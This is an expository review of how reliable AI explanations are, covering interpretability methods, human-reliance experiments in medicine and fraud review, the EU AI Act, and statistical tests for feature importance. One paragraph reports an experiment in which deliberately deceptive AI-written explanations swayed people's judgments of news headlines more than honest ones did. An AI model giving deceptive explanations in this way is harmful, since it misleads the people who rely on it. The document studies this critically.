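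Preferring the smallest circuit would not identify the correct one, because *A* alone and *B* alone are equally small. A different intervention can distinguish the circuits. If the researcher sets *A* to 1 when *X* is 0, the real output becomes 1, but the circuit containing only *B* predicts 0. Setting *B* to 1 when *X* is 0 likewise rules out the circuit containing only *A*, which leaves only the circuit with both components.

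Any of the three circuits is enough to predict the model's normal behaviour, but the ambiguity matters to someone who wants to remove that behaviour, because *B* would still produce it after *A* was deleted. Researchers have seen this in real networks and call it the hydra effect. The toy example is easy to resolve because it has only two components and the researcher knows where they are. A large network may have many backup routes that operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose them.

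### Replies to the criticism

Some researchers regard these as faults of particular methods, which better methods will fix. The history of saliency maps partly supports this view, since many methods did respond to random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* replies that many of the proposed fixes, such as random baselines and limits on the complexity of probes, are themselves statistical. That is true, but a method with a good baseline built in is still a better method, so the reply doesn't refute the view. The reply is weakest for circuits, because no analysis of ordinary prompts could have separated *A* from *B*.

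A more interesting objection is that random networks contain real structure. Heap and colleagues make this case themselves. Suppose a list of activations *x* is a mixture *Dz* of a few active elements *z*, such as the words in a sentence. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights *W* gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

which is a new mixture of the same few elements. A sparse autoencoder may therefore be able to recover them after the random layer. In toy experiments, random networks with non-linear steps also seemed to preserve this structure or even make it sharper. On this view the "Stark" unit is a correct discovery about the network's activations, and becomes a false one only if someone presents it as evidence of what training taught the network.

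The objection is sound, and it means the random-network results don't prove that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanation scores clearly distinguished trained from random single-layer networks, and in which sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

Other researchers defend exploration. A researcher who notices that neuron 221 responds to questions about songs has a useful hypothesis, and demanding a full statistical test at that stage would stifle the work. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory studies from its standards. But readers can easily mistake a striking example for an established finding. It takes little extra work to test a neuron on a second text collection, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did, before naming it.

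A more radical answer is to train networks to be interpretable from the start, rather than explain them afterward. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights from the company Guide Labs. They first built a system that labels text with more than 33,000 concepts, then trained the model to pass its predictions through a layer that represents those concepts. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from that layer, including a part that has no human label. They also hid tokens at random during training. Because the model was trained on inputs with missing tokens, researchers can remove a token without creating the kind of unnatural input that causes problems for LIME.

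Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. They also found that the penalty for adding the layer did not grow with scale, while their measures of interpretability improved. Independent confirmation would weaken the common assumption that a capable language model has to be opaque.

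The design removes one source of error, because nobody has to guess how the concepts combine to produce the score. It doesn't show how the layers below decide that a concept is present. The names also come from an automatic labelling system, so a concept could actually mean "the English words" or "ends with a full stop". Madsen and colleagues developed both the model and the measures they use to judge its interpretability, so someone else would need to test the named concepts on new kinds of text.

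## How misleading explanations and false alarms change trust

Few people who rely on a model can test it as a researcher would, by removing a feature or trying new kinds of data. A doctor, for example, sees a risk estimate, perhaps with an explanation, and has to decide whether to act on it. A convincing explanation may lead the doctor to follow a wrong estimate, while many false alarms, or an earlier explanation that turned out to be nonsense, may lead the doctor to ignore a correct one.

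### Trust and justified reliance

Trust is the belief that a system performs well, and reliance is acting on its output. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) call these perceived and demonstrated trust, and warn that people who say they trust a system may not rely on it. Reliance is justified when people follow the system's correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Overreliance is following a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one.

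Suppose a doctor makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses with help from a model that is right in 80 of them. Without explanations, the doctor follows 70 of the 80 right outputs and 10 of the 20 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong output gives the right answer, so the doctor is right 70 + 10 = 80 times. With explanations, the doctor follows 78 of the right outputs and 18 of the wrong ones, and is still right 78 + 2 = 80 times.

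The doctor's accuracy has not changed, but overreliance has risen, with the doctor now accepting 90 per cent of the model's wrong outputs instead of 50 per cent. A researcher would miss this by measuring only trust, which would make the explanations look like a success, or only accuracy, which would suggest they made no difference. The researcher would have to analyse the cases where the model was right separately from those where it was wrong.

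### Convincing reasons for wrong predictions

Sadeghi and colleagues tested overreliance with a system that chose its answers at random, so its explanations contained no real reasons for them. They asked 162 people to predict whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day in a place in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. Each participant made eight predictions and could change each one after seeing the system's answer. The researchers picked cases so that half of the system's answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the other also saw explanations.

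The explanations contained no false statements about the data. For example, participants were told that a woman had a low risk of stroke because 86.36 per cent of people with similar values for seven listed features were also at low risk. The software could produce a reason for any answer, because if fewer than 60 per cent of similar cases supported the answer, it switched to a counterfactual explanation, which listed features that would have to change for a different answer.

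The stroke explanation also left out the number of similar people and the base rate. The 86.36 per cent could mean 19 people out of 22, and with a sample that small the true share could be between about 65 and 97 per cent. If 95 per cent of everyone in the records was at low risk, then 86 per cent among people similar to this woman would be a reason to worry about her.

When participants' first predictions differed from the system's, those who saw explanations were more likely to switch to the system's prediction. Among people with no confidence in their first prediction, an estimated 87 per cent switched with explanations and 71 per cent without. Among confident people, the shares were 14 and 10 per cent. Overall, explanations roughly doubled the odds of switching, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be very small. People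 who saw explanations also said they trusted the system more.

The experiment had no group with faithful explanations, so the effect may come from having any explanation at all. The result is most relevant to tasks in which people cannot easily check the answer. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that explanations can expose errors when checking is easy, as they did for the students who noticed snow in the wolf photographs. When checking is hard, people may treat the explanation as a substitute for checking.

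Technical training does not remove the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists, whose job includes finding faults in models, use explanation tools on a dataset with common faults planted in it. They then surveyed 197 more. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. The 200 people who judged dog-breed classifiers did little better at rejecting one that relied on a shortcut, unless the researchers had warned them.

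Language models can write explanations that are more persuasive than a list of scores. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, asked 1,192 people to judge whether news headlines were true. A wrong verdict changed people's beliefs more when it came with a deceptive explanation than when it appeared alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, though people found them less credible when the reasons did not logically support the verdict. The researchers produced the deceptive text deliberately, so the experiment does not measure how often ordinary explanations mislead people.

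### Clinicians shown wrong predictions

Clinicians can check a model's prediction against their medical knowledge and the patient's images, which should make errors easier to catch. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 American hospital clinicians, who read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without AI help, they were right 73 per cent of the time.

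Predictions from a standard model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with saliency maps. The researchers also used deliberately biased models, including one that favoured a pneumonia diagnosis for patients aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without saliency maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The maps therefore did not make the harm worse, but they did not protect clinicians from a biased model either, and such protection is one of the main reasons for providing explanations.

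A smaller experiment had similar results. In the preprint *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic conditions from photographs of children's faces. Each geneticist judged 18 photographs alone and then again with a model's prediction, which was wrong by design for a third of the photographs. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw saliency maps and scores for regions such as the eyes and mouth.

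| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy when the model was right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Change in accuracy when the model was wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Change in confidence when the model was right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Change in confidence when the model was wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The geneticists who saw explanations seem to have become more doubtful when the model was wrong, as a good explanation should make them, but they followed its wrong answers just as often. The differences in confidence, measured on a scale from −2 to 2, are small, and the groups may be too small to establish them.

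On these figures, the model would do more harm than good if it were wrong in more than about 47 per cent of cases, or 42 per cent when it also gives explanations. Many medical models have a lower overall error rate, but their positive predictions for rare conditions are often wrong far more frequently.

An explanation can also be wrong while the recommendation stays the same. He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, gave eight doctors a model's recommended insulin doses for hospital patients. In ten cases, they shuffled the explanation so that its scores were attached to the wrong features, without telling the doctors. The system's benefit shrank or reversed, and the four junior doctors were especially vulnerable.

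The measure of benefit combined dose accuracy with the doctor's confidence, so the result does not show how much the dosing itself got worse. Some doctors may have lost confidence because they noticed that the explanation made no sense, which would have been reasonable. The size of the effect is also very uncertain because there were only eight doctors and ten cases.

The study's supposedly correct explanations have a different weakness. He and colleagues added penalties to the regression that calculates the attribution scores, so that the scores would better match medical knowledge. In one case, a patient's blood glucose had risen after a cut in insulin. This combination was a reason for a lower dose in the original explanation, but became a reason for a higher dose after a constraint was added.

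After several such changes, the explanation's top ten items included 81 per cent of the factors that specialists had named as most important, up from 59 per cent. The constraints applied only to the explanations, so if the insulin model had responded to glucose in the wrong direction, the corrected explanation would have hidden the fault. Doctors' confidence averaged 8.5 out of 10 with these explanations, compared with 7.8 when they saw only the recommended dose. Their doses were slightly closer to the specialists', but the difference was not significant.

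Some evidence suggests that explanations of wrong predictions can help. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* describes tasks in which people without medical training interpreted radiology reports. In tasks where both their own judgments and the AI's prediction were wrong, seeing the explanation moved their judgments to the right answer. The paper suggests that explanations could therefore make models trained on small datasets more useful. This is plausible if people can compare the AI's reasons with a report, but less likely in a task such as stroke prediction, where the measurements are unfamiliar and a layperson can check little.

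### What explanations add to a prediction

To find out whether explanations help clinicians, researchers need to compare predictions with and without them. Two studies of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, made this comparison. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles. The model named recognised signs of melanoma and marked where they appeared. It had learned these signs from dermatologists' annotations, so its explanations were partly built in and not purely post-hoc.

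The predictions improved the clinicians' accuracy, but adding explanations made no significant further difference. The explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12 per cent and their trust in the system by about 18 per cent. Agreement with the model's wrong predictions rose from 63 to 68 per cent, but the increase was not significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 11 points.

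Clinicians did not adjust their trust to the system's uncertainty. Their average trust score was 6.95 when it reported high confidence and 6.96 when it reported low confidence. When clinicians agreed with the diagnosis, they trusted the system slightly more if its reasons matched their own. The correlation was only 0.09, but it suggests that the plausibility of the reasons had some effect on trust.

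The later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), used a more accurate model and showed only the model's most confident explanation. The 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images each, and their accuracy rose from 79.9 per cent with predictions alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations. The gain was statistically significant and amounts to roughly one more correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

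The dermatologists always saw the explanations after they had already seen the same images without them, so some of the gain could come from practice or a second look. Chanda and colleagues argue that doctors remember few medical images, which reduces this concern but does not remove it. A control group that saw the images twice without explanations would have settled the question. The result was also not significant among the 25 dermatologists who used a dedicated eye-tracking device, though that group was small.

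In a third comparison, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 scans. For this study, Jin, Fatehi and their colleagues compared 16 explanation methods and chose SmoothGrad for how truthfully it described the model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reports that the saliency maps added nothing significant to the predictions.

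| Study | No model | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation | Significant gain from explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First melanoma study, 116 clinicians | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% | No |
| Later melanoma study, 76 dermatologists | Not tested | 79.9% | 82.7% | Yes |
| Brain tumours, 35 neurosurgeons | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% | No |

The model for brain tumours was 88.0 per cent accurate, so a surgeon could have reached about the same accuracy by copying its answers. The maps could have added much only by helping surgeons recognise the model's mistakes. Of the decisions surgeons changed after seeing the maps, 31 per cent changed for the worse.

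Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The median study had ten clinicians, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. Trust improved in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and diagnostic decisions improved in 23 of 34. The reviewers counted the neurosurgeon study among those 23 because accuracy was higher with both the prediction and the map than with neither. But almost all of that gain came from the prediction, so the count overstates the evidence for explanations.

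Only six studies directly tested whether explanations protected clinicians from the model's mistakes. Two found that they did, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians followed the model's prediction 86 per cent of the time on cases the researchers had chosen because the model got them wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed.

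The two successes used a different approach. One gave clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed them similar past cases before they decided. Ud Din and colleagues think these methods work because clinicians have to compare alternatives instead of looking passively at a highlighted area. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the studies had only 10 and 16 participants.

Laboratory results may not carry over to a busy hospital. During routine work in one emergency department, 45 doctors received a model's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19, along with saliency maps. The model was accurate, but the doctors did not change their diagnoses.

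Some experiments cannot detect overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases where the advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will improve their accuracy, including a meaningless explanation.

### False alarms and lost trust

Alarms can be useful even when most of them are false, though ignoring them can then seem sensible. About 12 per cent of the Epic sepsis model's alerts were correct, but a patient with an alert was still nearly twice as likely as average to have sepsis. A doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right seven times in eight, but would also have dismissed the alerts for patients who did have sepsis.

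Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) measured this kind of response to ordinary medical software in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder in the same visit, and a further 10 per cent less likely for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones.

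Clinicians did not respond less over time to a newly introduced reminder, so simple habituation does not explain the result. The number of alerts and the share that contained nothing new to clinicians seem to have mattered more. The study is good evidence that clinicians discount frequent, uninformative alerts. It is indirect evidence about false alarms from machine learning, because these reminders came from fixed rules and a repeated reminder is not necessarily a false alarm.

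People can also abandon a good model after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The study is direct evidence of this loss of trust, though the algorithm's forecasts came without explanations.

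Much less evidence exists about what happens when people discover an error in an explanation. Fewer students trusted the wolf classifier after seeing LIME's explanations, but the classifier was bad, so the loss of trust was justified. Sadeghi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust. They suggest that a persuasive explanation can make people more forgiving of a mistake they notice.

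A doctor who catches one bad explanation may go on to reject the model's correct predictions. This is an inference, but a reasonable one, because an explanation can look wrong when the prediction is right, for instance when it ranks a suppressor variable first. The doctor could then easily conclude that the model is unreliable. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same doctors after they discovered the error. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that examined how clinicians' reliance changed over time.

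### Fraud analysts and the design of experiments

In fraud review, as in medical diagnosis, a model flags suspicious cases and a person decides what to do. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) studied professional analysts who reviewed online purchases. An earlier experiment in the same setting had suggested that post-hoc explanations were useful. They repeated it under conditions closer to the analysts' real work and found no evidence that the explanations helped.

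One of their changes was to account for the money at stake in each decision. Suppose explanations help an analyst catch five more fraudulent purchases of $20 each but also lead the analyst to approve one of $2,000. The analyst's accuracy would improve, with four more correct decisions, but the company would lose $1,900 more.

The experiment weakens the case for relying on simplified experiments. The strep-throat study was also simplified, since a real system would sometimes have given wrong advice. A larger study or a different method might still find that explanations help with fraud review.

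### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Lawmakers have often treated explanations as a protection for the people a model affects. The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organisations that use it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Developers must also supply instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and any foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm.

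Article 13 requires the instructions to describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable". It does not require a SHAP chart or any other post-hoc explanation. A hospital deciding how to respond to alarms could find a good estimate of the false-alarm rate among patients like its own more useful than a list of features beside each alarm.

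Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely on them too much, and can disregard or override an output. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them. The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the new dates are December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

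Article 86 gives people the right to ask for an explanation when a decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system has serious consequences for them. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A refused borrower would get this explanation from the lender.

Ud Din and colleagues warn against assuming that any explanation makes a system safer, and the experiments support this warning. An organisation could give every user an explanation without making wrong outputs easier to recognise. Whether an explanation satisfies the law is partly for courts and regulators to decide, and the evidence gives them good reason to ask how users behave when the system is wrong.

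### Explanations between opposed parties

A hospital and its doctors both want to find errors in a risk model, but a rejected loan applicant may want to challenge a decision that the lender may want to defend. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations are a poor safeguard when interests conflict in this way.

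A complex model's decision rarely has a single correct post-hoc explanation. Different methods give different answers, and each requires choices about settings and reference data. The party that provides the explanation usually makes those choices. The recipient sees one decision and one explanation, so they cannot tell whether another reasonable choice would have given a different answer.

In the two-feature hospital model, changing the reference patient reduced the score for age to 0. A lender could likewise choose reference applicants from the same area as a refused applicant, and the postcode would score 0 even if it had strongly affected the decision. The lender would have calculated every score correctly, and the applicant could not prove that the explanation was wrong.

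Repeated SHAP runs can give different main reasons for the same refusal, so a lender could run the same method several times and send the applicant the least embarrassing list. Surrogates leave even more room for choice, as the bail experiment with law students showed.

A regulator could prevent a lender from choosing the most favourable explanation after the decision by prescribing one explanation method, with fixed settings and reference data. The lender could still train the model with that method in mind, choosing from equally accurate models the one whose explanations looked best. The regulator would also have to justify its choice of method, and no single method suits every purpose.

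Bordt and colleagues also point out that an auditor with full access to the model can test it directly, so they have little need for the provider's explanation. For example, the auditor could change the postcode in many applications to see whether it affects the decisions. An auditor without such access has to take the explanation largely on trust, so post-hoc explanations give outside auditors the least protection when they have the fewest other ways to check the model.

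Some explanations are easier to hold a provider to than others. If a lender tells an applicant that an income above $3,000 would have meant approval, the applicant can apply again after a pay rise. The statement protects the applicant if the lender has to honour it, even after retraining the model. A list of attribution scores does not commit the lender to any future decision.

The objection is much weaker when both sides want the truth. Developers who use a saliency map to find faults in their own model have no reason to choose a misleading one, and they can check what they find by changing the image. But interests can differ even in medicine. A company that sells a risk model to hospitals benefits if doctors trust it, and the company usually decides which explanations they see.

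## How to test an explanation before relying on it

A hospital that builds its own model has the code and the training data, so unlike a refused borrower, it can test an explanation before showing it to anyone. Suppose its model, trained on 300 patients, ranks lactate first, base deficit second and weekend admission third, and an analyst has to decide whether doctors should see that ranking.

### Write down the claim

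"Lactate is the most important risk factor" could mean that the model's output depends heavily on lactate, that patients with high lactate deteriorate more often, or that lowering a patient's lactate would help. The analyst can check a claim about the model by running the model. Checking a claim about patients requires data on patients, preferably new ones, and checking a claim about treatment requires an experiment or strong assumptions about causes.

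Researchers often rely on explanations without testing them. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42 per cent drew conclusions about the data instead of the model. One of these papers treated SHAP scores as a guide to which smartphone features customers prefer.

Ragodos and colleagues then simulated data in which they knew each feature's effect. Even when the effects were linear, the features independent and the model accurate, SHAP and LIME often got the direction of an effect wrong. In a linear model, SHAP scores a feature as *w*(*x* − *E*[*x*]), the feature's weight multiplied by the patient's distance from the average. If lactate raises risk, a patient with below-average lactate gets a negative score, and a reader could conclude that lactate lowers risk. Dividing the score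 by the distance from the average recovers the weight. In more complex models, this correction reduces the problem but does not remove it. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that explanations can suggest hypotheses about data but cannot confirm them.

### Rerun, retrain and resample

The cheapest test is to explain the same model many times. Conti and colleagues, who ran each explanation 50 times, measure how much the scores of neighbouring features overlap. If two scores vary normally with the same standard deviation *σ*, and their averages differ by Δ, the separation between them is

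$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. The separation is 0 when the scores overlap completely and approaches 1 as they move apart. A gap of 2*σ* gives 0.81, and a gap of half of *σ* gives only 0.33. The analyst chooses a minimum separation and cuts the ranking off at the first pair that falls below it. This catches randomness in the explanation method. It cannot catch anything wrong with the model, which stays the same throughout.

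The next test is to retrain the model with new random seeds. Caraker and colleagues recommend training *M* models and computing, for each pair of features,

$$Z = \frac{\bar D}{s/\sqrt{M}}$$

where *D̄* is the average difference between the two features' importance scores and *s* is the standard deviation of that difference across models. They treat a pair as unstable if *Z* is between −1.96 and 1.96. Suppose lactate scores 0.02 higher than base deficit on average over 25 models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. *Z* is then 1, and the analyst should report a tie. Five models are enough for a quick screen, but Caraker and colleagues accept that such a small test will miss some differences.

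A single model's ranking can be unreliable even when *Z* is large. If the average gap were 0.05, *Z* would be 2.5, but about 31 per cent of the models would still put base deficit first, assuming the differences are normally distributed. The analyst should report the range of ranks as well as the average. Averaging the scores across models makes the order much more stable. With a gap of Δ and a standard deviation of *σ*, it takes about 2.71*σ*²/Δ² models to reduce the chance of a reversed order to 5 per cent, or 11 models in this example.

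It is uncertain how close the weights of two features can be before the features' order becomes unstable. Caraker and colleagues trained 20 gradient-boosting models on simulated data with two features whose correlation was 0.9. The order reversed about 48 per cent of the time when the true weights were 1.05 and 0.95, but never when they were 1.10 and 0.90. However, the same paper estimates elsewhere that, at this correlation, the weights would have to differ by about 0.9 for the order to be stable. An analyst should measure the variation directly instead of relying on either figure.

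A patient's averaged SHAP scores exactly explain the average prediction of all 25 models, provided every run used the same reference patients. If the hospital uses only one of the models, the average could hide how that model differs from the others. Caraker and colleagues average absolute scores, which can overstate a feature's effect on the average prediction. If a feature scores +0.1 for every patient in half the models and −0.1 in the other half, its effects cancel, but its average absolute score is still 0.1.

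The analyst can use the bootstrap to test how much the ranking depends on particular patients. Each bootstrap sample is made by drawing 300 patients at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and the model is retrained on each sample. Changing only the seed does not test this, because the 300 patients stay the same. If lactate ranks anywhere from first to ninth across the samples, the analyst should not present it to doctors as the leading factor.

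The bootstrap does not reliably expose coincidences. Suppose weekend admission has a correlation of 0.15 with deterioration in the original data by chance. In the resamples, the correlation will vary around 0.15, not 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so it will be positive more than 99 per cent of the time. An analyst could easily mistake that consistency for evidence of a real pattern.

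### Run the analysis where there is nothing to find

A null control tests for coincidences more directly. The analyst shuffles the outcomes among the 300 patients, so that any remaining link with the features is accidental, and repeats the whole analysis, including feature selection and tuning. The result to record might be the highest importance score that any feature receives. After *B* such runs, the Monte Carlo p-value is

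$$\hat p = \frac{1+\text{number of null runs that equal or beat the real result}}{B+1}$$

If the real result beats all 20 null runs, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048. The 1 in the numerator counts the real run. If there were nothing to find, the real run would be one of 21 similar runs, with a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. If one null run matched the real result, *p* would rise to 2/21, or about 0.095. With 100 null runs, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.0099.

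Recording the highest score in each shuffled run also accounts for the number of features, because each run has the same 40 chances as the original analysis to produce a high score by coincidence. Shuffling can also reveal a faulty procedure. If the analyst selected features on all the data before cross-validating, the same procedure would make models appear accurate on shuffled data too.

Shuffling the labels cannot expose a shortcut or a suppressor variable. Both improve predictions in the training data, so a model that uses them will beat models trained on shuffled labels.

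Analysts can find out what training added to a neural network by comparing it with copies whose weights have been randomised. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* used this control in probing experiments. The apparent evidence that BERT had learned the tone of film reviews disappeared, but the final layers of Pythia-160m still beat the random networks on geography by about 25 standard deviations. Analysts can also randomise one block of layers to see what that block contributes, or use a partly trained network to see when the information appeared.

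### Correct for the number of tests

An analyst who calculates a p-value for each feature has to correct for the number of features tested. Suppose five of ten features have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.045, and the other five have p-values above 0.1. Without a correction, the first five are significant at the 5 per cent level.

The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here ten, which gives a limit of 0.005 and leaves one feature. It limits the chance of any false selection to at most 5 per cent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected features that are false, counted as zero if none are selected. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05*k*/10. The features with the *k* smallest p-values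 pass.

| p-value | Uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Benjamini–Hochberg | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | Passes | 0.005 | Passes | Passes |
| 0.008 | Passes | 0.010 | Passes | Fails |
| 0.02 | Passes | 0.015 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.03 | Passes | 0.020 | Fails | Fails |
| 0.045 | Passes | 0.025 | Fails | Fails |
| Five above 0.1 | Fail | 0.030 to 0.050 | Fail | Fail |

Benjamini–Hochberg is a good choice for a shortlist of features to study further, where an occasional false positive does little harm. Bonferroni is safer if doctors will act on each feature. A null control needs enough runs to produce p-values as small as the chosen method requires. With ten features, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.005 or less, so the analyst needs at least 199 runs, for which the smallest possible p-value is 1/200.

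The false discovery rate is an average over many studies, and it can be misleading for a single study when features are correlated. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) warns that the share of false selections can then vary greatly from study to study. In an extreme case, if 95 of 100 hospitals select nothing and the other five select only false features, the false discovery rate is 5 per cent even though every hospital that reports a finding is wrong.

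### Knockoffs and stability selection

Ordinary p-values are hard to obtain for complex models. Knockoffs avoid them by giving each feature an artificial copy to compete with. The copies have the same correlations with one another and with the other features as the originals do, but the analyst generates them without using the outcomes, so they contain no extra information about who deteriorates. The analyst trains a model on the originals and copies together and subtracts each copy's importance from its original's to get a score *W*. An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of copies that win by a given margin therefore indicates how many irrelevant features have won by that margin. The analyst selects features with *W* of at least *t*, where *t* is the smallest margin that satisfies

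$$\frac{1+\#\{j: W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j: W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

and *q* is the chosen false discovery rate.

The method works for any relationship between features and outcome and any number of features. It assumes that the patients are independent and that the analyst knows how the features are distributed. Forty features have 780 correlations to estimate, which is a lot for 300 patients. But the hospital could estimate them from thousands of other admissions, because this step does not use outcomes. Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs to genetic data on Crohn's disease and made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis, although that does not establish how many of the extra ones are real.

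Knockoffs are poorly suited to short lists of features. The numerator is at least 1, so the method selects nothing unless at least 1/*q* features pass together, as *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) explains. At a 5 per cent rate that means 20 features, so knockoffs could never select anything in the ten-feature example.

Strong correlations between features also weaken the method. *Improving knockoffs with conditional calibration* (2022) points out that the copies may then have to resemble their originals closely, which makes the comparison between even a strong feature and its copy noisy. Lactate and base deficit have a correlation of 0.9, so if the analyst treats the two alike, each copy must have a correlation of at least 0.8 with its original.

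In this method, a feature is "irrelevant" if it adds nothing to the prediction once the other features are known. Knockoffs can therefore select a suppressor variable, such as age in the blood-pressure example, which a test of age alone would reject. They can also find a pair of genes that matter only in combination, which separate tests would miss. The analyst has to decide whether to claim that a feature improves predictions or that it is itself linked to the disease.

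In stability selection, the analyst draws many random halves of the data, runs a feature-selection method on each, and keeps the features selected in most of them. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, tested this on data about vitamin production in 115 bacterial samples, with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the measurements of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could have a real link with vitamin production. Lasso tuned by cross-validation, the usual approach, selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes chosen were all unshuffled, and a version with extra randomness ranked all six unshuffled genes above every shuffled one.

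The method also limits the expected number of false selections, *E*(*V*):

$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi-1}\cdot\frac{q^2}{p}$$

Here *p* is the number of features, *q* is now the average number selected from each half, and *π* is the share of halves in which a feature must appear. If the hospital selects five of its 40 features each time and requires them to appear in 90 per cent of halves, it should expect at most 0.78 false selections. If it selects only two each time, the limit falls to 0.125, but it would miss real predictors more often.

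Meinshausen and Bühlmann assume that the selection method does no worse than random guessing and that irrelevant features are interchangeable. According to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014), the second assumption means in practice that every irrelevant feature has the same chance of being selected. This is doubtful in hospital data, where some irrelevant features are correlated with real predictors. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) introduced a version that splits the data into pairs of non-overlapping halves. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that this version's error limits need neither assumption.

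Stability selection can also miss a real effect that two features share. If Lasso chooses lactate in half the subsamples and base deficit in the other half, neither will reach a 90 per cent selection threshold. The analyst can avoid this by counting how often at least one of them appears. But no version of the method will remove a shortcut, because a shortcut predicts the outcome in every subsample.

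### What an uncertainty interval covers

Some tools print an interval around each SHAP or LIME score, and readers need to know what varied to produce it. In the two-feature hospital model, age contributes 0.10 to the older patient's risk if it is added first and 0.30 if it is added second. Software that samples 100 random feature orders would estimate a score of about 0.20, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly ±0.02. With 10,000 orders, the interval shrinks to ±0.002, even though the software has no more information about patients.

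An interval around a LIME coefficient can likewise shrink as the software generates more altered copies of the patient's data. If the model is strongly curved near the patient, the result may be a precise estimate of a line that fits the model badly.

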